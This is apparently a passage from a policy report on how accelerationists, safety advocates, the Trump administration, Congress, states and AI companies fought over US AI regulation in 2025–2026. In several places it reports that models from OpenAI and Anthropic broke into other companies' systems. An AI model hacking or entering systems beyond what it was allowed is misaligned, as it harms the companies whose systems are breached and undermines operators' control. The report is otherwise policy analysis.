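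None of these studies tested the effect of the names. According to a proposal for research on AI campaigning on Manifund, a funding platform, almost nobody had studied how to mobilise people on the subject. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people the same policy proposal, attribute it at random to "AI safety advocates", "AI doomers" or nobody, and compare support for it. A second version could attribute an argument against regulation to "technology companies", "accelerationists" or "tech oligarchs". Including congressional staff and donors would be useful, because the names circulate mainly among people who already follow the dispute, and a label that doesn't sway voters might still make a politician reluctant to meet someone.

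## Was the second Trump administration an ally of the accelerationists?

The second Trump administration was a close ally of the accelerationists in 2025 but was divided in 2026. In its first year, it gave them most of what a president can give without Congress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some of Trump's most senior officials decided that the government should examine such models before release. Trump's accelerationist advisers weakened that plan but could not stop it.

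Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement to arise when allies are available. The accelerationists organised without an ally in the White House. They fought SB 1047 under a Democratic president and won a veto from a Democratic governor. But their demands grew once Trump returned. Within four months the House had passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have had little chance under Biden.

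### What accelerationists gained in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters took the repeal of the order's testing and reporting requirements as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. Accelerationists welcomed the revocation, but they can claim only part of the credit because Trump had promised it in December 2023, seven months before Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him.

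The accelerationists had more to do with the administration's appointments. Trump made David Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and hired Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz as senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, another of the firm's partners, became head of the federal personnel office.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Andreessen had made the same accusation in 2023 against people he called "Bootleggers".

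By the end of the year the accelerationists had done well with the president and badly with Congress:

| What accelerationists wanted | What they had by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| No federal testing or reporting duties for developers | Trump had revoked Biden's order |
| No licences and no new AI regulator | The administration had created neither |
| Support for open models | The White House had endorsed them |
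| Faster construction of data centres | Trump had ordered agencies to speed up permits |
| One national rule in place of state laws | The Senate had rejected a ban on state regulation, and Trump had signed an order against state laws that could not repeal them |

### What the Action Plan kept

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which contained more than 90 proposals. Most were meant to speed up AI by removing rules, encouraging open models and building data centres and power plants. But its writers also included several measures that safety advocates supported:

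- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- The government would fund research on controlling AI systems, making them more robust and explaining why they behave as they do.
- Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.
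- Agencies would prepare for AI incidents and enforce export controls on advanced chips more strictly.

None of these measures required AI developers to test a model or delay a release, so they were compatible with what most accelerationists believed. Even bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders, had called work on alignment valuable. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, helped draft the plan.

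The plan was also only a statement of policy. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January hearing, treated it as a source of ideas for later legislation. The only witness at the hearing was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

### How Mythos divided the White House

Conservatives were already competing for Trump's attention when 2026 began. Steve Bannon called the contest "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (Mitchell 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). After Mythos was announced, Trump's own officials began to disagree too.

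Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had seldom dealt with AI but took his concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent also thought the government was moving too slowly. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that he clashed over this with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

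The officials who wanted oversight wanted only a little. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for AI "just like an FDA drug", meaning that a federal agency would approve models before sale. Wiles and Sacks quickly played down the idea, and Hassett backed away from it. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) also reported that CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers, but that its staff were told days later, without explanation, to take the web page down.

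Sacks argued that the real danger came from abroad. He expected Chinese and other foreign models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and he wanted the government to strengthen its defences instead of policing American laboratories. This was a good reason to improve cybersecurity but a weaker one for leaving American models unexamined, as became clear that summer when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

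Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. Sacks had attended briefings that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. But on the day of the ceremony he, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each phoned Trump, who called off the signing while some invited executives were still on their way to Washington. According to a Politico account relayed by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

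OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the draft, so Sacks was not speaking for the whole industry. He also did not win outright. According to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, Wiles took charge of a group that tried to revive the order. On 2 June Trump signed a smaller version without a ceremony. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that it asked for models 30 days before release. A clause quoted in the Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* ruled out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

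That clause only partly answered Sacks's second objection, since a later president could replace the order as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's. His first objection also had some merit. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, lawyers at Taft advised developers that taking part, though voluntary, might become an industry norm. They also noted that the order was the first of Trump's AI orders to give the government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced models.

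### Voluntary reviews and export controls

The reviews built on work CAISI was already doing. Under agreements with the main developers, its staff test models before release for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this process to the Biden administration, whose AI Safety Institute was CAISI's predecessor. Trump's officials had kept one of the safety advocates' gains from 2023 and were now expanding it.

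*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not easily judge how strict the reviews were. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Axios, 2026) reported that in early September the White House had finished a framework for the reviews but had not released it. Officials were still debating whether to create a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks opposed any new regulator, and the United States was urging other G20 countries not to set up new organisations to oversee AI.

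The administration went much further with one company. Little more than a week after Trump ruled out licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could later extend to other laboratories. Accelerationists had spent two years warning that officials would decide which models people could use. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a pattern of decisions about individual companies, with few published standards from which others could learn what to expect. A start-up could find that harder to deal with than a written rule.

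### Sacks, Michael and the limits of the factions

Sacks won his biggest victory after he had left his position as czar. Trump had chosen him for the job in December 2024, and he still held it on 25 March 2026, when the White House named the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with him and Kratsios as co-chairs. He stepped down as czar later that month but kept the council post. When he telephoned Trump in May, he was an adviser with no office to run, and by September the press was calling him an outside adviser.

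Krishnan also planned to leave by the end of June. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, took over much of their work inside the White House, including the effort to override state AI laws. The accelerationists had lost staff there but could still reach the president.

Accounts differ on where Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, stood. Curi puts him with Sacks among those who feared that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. But in May, insiders described him and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as more cautious than Sacks because they feared that rivals could exploit AI, according to a Politico account relayed by The Daily Beast. WIRED reported that Michael mainly wanted the Pentagon to get early access to new models. These accounts are consistent if his priority was military advantage, since he would then want the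 government to see powerful models early and would resist any rule that delayed them.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with Zuckerberg and Musk. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to:

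- set up "robust internal controls" on its AI systems;
- hire an independent auditor to check whether those controls work;
- form a committee of its board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

The companies also promised to work to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

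Safety advocates got an admission in the accord that the companies' controls needed outside checking, but the accord let no one stop a release, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

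The administration had a principled case for avoiding legislation. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it, because AI was changing so fast that rigid laws could immediately become obsolete and have unintended effects. He and other officials also argued that audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight.

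Kupor was right about technical thresholds such as those in SB 1047, which cheaper computing would soon have made outdated. His argument is less convincing against general duties. A law requiring an outside audit would not become outdated when models improved, and the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Securities law is also an incomplete substitute. It may punish a company that hides an auditor's warning from investors, but it offers little to a hospital that the company's AI has hacked.

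### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his new official name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, heads it. The three vice-chairs are Kupor, Michael and the Federal Trade Commission chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are also members, while Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise from outside the government. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles.

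Clayton's first task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it should be due around 1 February 2027. It must cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. The Force must also plan for AI-enabled threats to society while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture", a phrase that resembles Andreessen Horowitz's language. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

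By early December the Force had published neither its report nor any recommendations. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) still presented it as having "a chance" to strengthen national security. The item links to an opinion piece by Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush.

### What incidents and public opinion changed

AI's new capabilities and failures changed the administration's policy more visibly than public opinion did. Voters were uneasy about AI throughout 2025, while Trump was removing AI rules. The television station KQ2 dated the change of mood in Washington to early 2026, when complex AI agents became mainstream and then, in April, Mythos was announced. Officials were drafting an order within weeks.

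The week Trump cancelled the May signing, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists sent him an open letter urging him to require testing and approval of powerful models. The next day the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures deserve some caution, but other polls also found that most Republicans were worried about AI. Trump went against much of his own base that week because three technology investors and executives called him.

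Events over the summer made that harder to repeat. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described how policy proposals that had looked like thought exercises became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good. The midterm elections were then less than seven weeks away. The accord let Trump show concern without adopting a rule, and on the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He also continued to support data centres, although officials had planned to avoid that subject at the G20 meeting because it had become an election issue.

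### Was the government captured?

One reading of this record is that the accelerationists had captured the government. Investors ran its AI policy in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's science council included a representative of Andreessen Horowitz. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found the council's membership more narrowly focused on technology development than before. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. The cancelled signing is the best evidence of capture, because Sacks and his allies overturned weeks of work by several agencies in a day.

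The other reading is that the government had its own aims, mainly beating China, protecting national security and keeping the economy growing, and that these often coincided with what accelerationists wanted. This reading explains more of what the government did in 2026. A government captured by accelerationists would hardly have revived the order twelve days later or restricted an American company's models. Accelerationists also had no obvious use for the channel for handling AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September.

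The government was more accelerationist about a slowdown than the heads of three leading AI developers, apparently because it feared losing its lead. In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time for evaluating new models, and Altman and Musk supported the idea. According to Riley, Clayton told CNBC that no American should think it a good strategy. He separately told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

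Officials had to decide what rivalry with China required, and Sacks was good at persuading Trump that it required leaving developers alone. Accelerationists had the most influence when the danger was hypothetical and the proposed rule would have covered every developer, and the least when a particular model seemed to threaten banks or government networks. The administration was therefore a valuable but unreliable ally to the countermovement. Trump could remove federal rules and postpone new ones, but he could not promise that his security officials would stay out of the industry.

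## Why did the fight move between the states, Congress and the White House?

The fight moved because each side could win in some places but not all. Safety advocates won laws in California and New York. Accelerationists had a friendly president, but a president cannot repeal a state law, and Congress twice declined to override the states in 2025. The accelerationists then tried executive orders, lawsuits and new bills. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and no court had struck down a state's AI law at the administration's request.

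### Why a defeat is seldom final

States can regulate companies that do business with their residents without Washington's permission. Congress can preempt state laws, but passing a bill usually takes a majority of the House, 60 of the Senate's 100 members to end debate, and the president's signature. Presidents can act alone and quickly, but only with powers they already have, and the next president can reverse what they do. Judges can strike down a state law if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. A group that loses in one of these venues can nearly always try another.

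AI companies generally offer the same model in every state, so safety advocates can change how companies behave across the country by winning in one large state. Accelerationists have to defeat bills state by state, year after year, unless Congress preempts them all at once. They would therefore have a reason to turn to Congress even if they had never lost a state fight.

### A ban inside a budget bill

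In May 2025, House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws through Congress by putting a ten-year moratorium in President Trump's budget bill. They were worried about future laws, because state legislators were introducing hundreds of AI bills, and were not responding to a defeat. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 less than eight months earlier, and Republicans had controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency since January.

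The moratorium's supporters chose the budget bill because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, without Democratic votes. But every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to give states new federal broadband money only if they stopped enforcing most of their AI laws. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return, which made it easier to oppose, and the populist revolt against it ended with the Senate voting 99–1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

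### California and New York

The states were already acting before the vote. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium. In California, Scott Wiener added the main safety provisions to SB 53 on 9 July, eight days after the Senate voted. The vote removed a threat to the bill, but Wiener had also been waiting for the report from Newsom's experts, which came out in June.

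Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report on each new model by the time they release it, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

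The RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing its text with a near copy of SB 53. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back some of the original provisions in negotiations. They kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new AI office in the state's financial regulator, but gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the penalties. The super PAC Leading the Future was already opposing Bores's run for Congress at the time. Hochul signed the act in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

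| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
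| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in Congress. They wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. Congress passes that bill every year, and few members like to vote against it. Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November.

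Two days later Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts released a letter urging fellow Democrats to oppose the whole defence bill (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). He reminded them of the 99–1 vote and accused "Big Tech" of sneaking the same provision into another bill at the last minute. Democrats had more power over the defence bill than over the budget because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Many state attorneys general and legislators from both parties also objected. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption, and negotiators published the final text without it.

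The White House had an alternative ready, an executive order against state AI laws. A draft had leaked on 19 November, the day after Trump endorsed the defence bill plan, so his advisers had evidently started work on it before they knew whether Congress would act.

### The December order

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It gave several parts of the government a role in stopping state laws:

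- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would become ineligible for certain leftover money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce laws of this kind.
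- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- Trump's advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would spare state laws on child safety, most data centre rules and the states' own use of AI.

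Farmer's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* notes that the order followed the failed effort in Congress and relied instead on the president's authority over federal agencies. That authority is much weaker than a statute. Trump argued in the order that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. The CHRO Association's *Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, written for corporate personnel chiefs, called this "an uncertain legal argument at best". The Supreme Court had made that argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them.

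The threat to funding could work without a court victory, because a legislator might drop a bill rather than risk the state's broadband money. It did not stop New York or Illinois. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315, another transparency bill for the largest models, in May 2026.

### Courts and agencies in 2026

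Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Trump's order named the act as a law that might force models to give false answers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI is in use.

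The original act faced pressure besides the lawsuits. Polis, a Democrat, had voiced doubts about it when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. The act had little to do with catastrophic risk, and Musk had supported SB 1047, so xAI's lawsuit doesn't show that he had turned against AI safety laws in general.

On 1 July, more than three months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed each of the administration's attempts at preemption, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

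### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

The administration still needed Congress, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent it a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft, which would override at least some state laws but keep some of the states' consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

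The most important proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does, and add independent checks. In exchange, it would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

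Even the draft's effect on existing laws was unclear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the laws on the most advanced models, known as frontier models. But according to a document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would "federalize" those laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

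Safety groups liked much of the draft but opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum into a "federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's support for preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

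House Democrats were divided too. Two others had joined Trahan in releasing the draft. Their Commission on AI, which was preparing policies in case the party won the midterms, opposed it within hours, according to law firm DLA Piper's briefing *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

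The sponsors gave some ground on 23 July by introducing a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt new state duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would not preempt general laws, rules for companies that use AI, or protections for minors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as targets of the FRONTIER Act.

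In return, the bill would go well beyond those state measures. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need an annual independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Developers could challenge a suspension in court, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. That would leave less room for improvised decisions such as Howard Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic.

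Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest safety proposal to date in remarks on the website Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to its preemption of state law and its lack of a way for employees to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The House sent the bill to committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action by September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

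### The case for and against one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that differing rules burden start-ups most because they have few lawyers. They also argue that if California's rules determine how companies build AI for everyone, people in other states live under laws made by legislators they cannot vote out. The federal government is also better placed to judge some of the dangers, because it has classified intelligence and staff who test advanced models.

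Obernolte and Trahan added that the states would still enforce the national standard. In answers about the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared this to the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and sue over violations, so enforcement would not depend on the federal government alone.

Opponents reply that states act when Congress does not. Congress has debated AI since 2023 without passing a general AI safety law, and it might take years to update one if it did. Privacy and child safety groups also object because a broad ban could remove protections unrelated to frontier models.

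The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety. Hochul modelled her changes on California's law, and neither law's main duties apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for rules on hiring, lending and chatbots, which vary more and affect far more businesses. Yet the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on frontier safety, where the patchwork is smallest, so it would do little for an ordinary start-up.

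The FRONTIER Act's value to safety advocates depends on how well the government would enforce it. Its audits and emergency powers would protect the public more than anything the states have passed, provided the commerce secretary used them. If the secretary licensed lenient auditors and never suspended a model, the country would have less protection than if states could keep passing new laws. The 2025 moratorium was much easier for advocates to reject because they would have given up state laws and gotten nothing in return.

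### After the midterms

In September 2026, after leading AI executives warned of catastrophe, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that House leaders disagreed about whether regulating AI was Congress's job. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI labs that wanted to slow down should do so themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called on Congress to act immediately. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, beginning in January 2027.

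Trahan changed her bill sixteen days after the election. Her new summary, dated 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum. States could keep or pass stricter laws, but federal law would override weaker ones. This would meet Carson's objection to a federal ceiling but give up most of the uniformity that companies want. It could also be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which law was more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but only for deaths, while federal law allowed three days but also covered hacking. Targeted News Service carried her announcement, which said the full text would follow.

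Senate Democrats agreed that they should act quickly but not on who should write the rules. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado released a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI, a temporary body that would work alongside the existing committees, and asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human control. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed a select committee before the election, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that the race to build such systems could destroy humanity (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

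*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. He also promised to strengthen oversight by the existing committees and to move bills that require independent evaluation and hold developers liable. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That committee could send bills directly to both chambers, a power that joint committees rarely have. The choice of committee matters because a committee can block a bill by never voting on it, and a new one would need time to hire staff and settle its authority.

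Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Londono recommended light rules because of the veto. But a president who wants to preempt state laws also needs Democratic votes, so each side has something to offer the other.

### Did defeats or elections move the fight?

The December order best fits the theory of venue shifting. Three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell agencies to consider a state's AI rules when giving out discretionary funds. When Congress again failed to act in the autumn, Trump expanded that idea into the December order. Opponents of preemption followed the fight to the White House, and EPIC contested the administration's claims at each step.

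Party control explains other moves better. Accelerationists had already won in California when they first asked Congress for preemption, and Republicans had just taken over in Washington. Safety groups objected to Trahan's ceiling from June, but she offered to replace it with a floor only after Democrats won the House.

In the states, party was a poor predictor of which side a governor would take. Democratic governors vetoed SB 1047, weakened the RAISE Act and replaced Colorado's law, while Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium. The losing side in a state didn't always move to a new venue either. The sponsors of SB 1047 lost in Sacramento in 2024 and won there a year later with a weaker bill.

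Defeats gave each side a reason to try another venue, and elections largely determined which federal venues were worth trying. But neither side abandoned a venue when it entered another. In the spring and summer of 2026, the administration was fighting Colorado in court, preparing an FTC statement and asking Congress for a law, while its opponents were defending state laws and lobbying over the Obernolte–Trahan bills. This supports Peleg's view over Meyer and Staggenborg's. Peleg argues that neither side can risk leaving an arena, and a California law, for example, is safe only as long as the federal government can't override it.

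## Why did the AI companies split, and why was Anthropic attacked?

The AI companies split because regulation would cost some of them more than others, and because their leaders disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Anthropic backed state safety laws that much of the industry had resisted, and accelerationists in the White House attacked it for doing so. Its most damaging fight, with the Pentagon in 2026, was mainly over how the military could use its models.

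### What each company had to protect

| Company | Business interest | Position on rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models, mainly to businesses | Supported SB 53 and wants mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models to consumers and businesses | Opposed SB 1047, but by September 2026 wanted mandatory federal rules for the largest laboratories |
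| Google | Builds its models into its search engine and cloud services | Objected to SB 1047 and asked in 2025 for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Sells advertising and has published the weights of many models | Objected to SB 1047 and in 2025 refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, which the other three signed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Owns shares in start-ups, many of which build on other companies' models | Wants the law to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development |

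These positions follow commercial interests fairly closely. As in the dispute over SB 1047, rules that hold developers responsible for misuse are a greater burden on a company with open models, such as Meta, than on one with closed models, such as Anthropic. Anthropic's business customers may also value its reputation for caution.

Commercial interests don't explain very well why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over SB 1047, because both sold closed models and would have had the same duties under the bill. A more likely reason is that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

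Anthropic also pressed Washington for rules. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company asked the White House to tighten chip export controls and oversee national security tests of AI models. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised the administration's support for data centres but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. It endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it.

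OpenAI changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it published an agenda (OpenAI, 2026) that supported the frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois. It wanted Congress to build on them and then preempt state laws on the same risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published that September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills, including one on auditors and one on children's use of companion chatbots. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said the recent jump in AI's capabilities had changed its mind. OpenAI's models had also broken into other companies' systems that summer, which made opposition to regulation harder to defend.

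### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025).

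Anthropic's reply was conciliatory. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei strongly agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should help people, for example through medical breakthroughs (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). He also said that AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Sacks had also accused the company of making "woke AI". Amodei promised that its models were not politically biased (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

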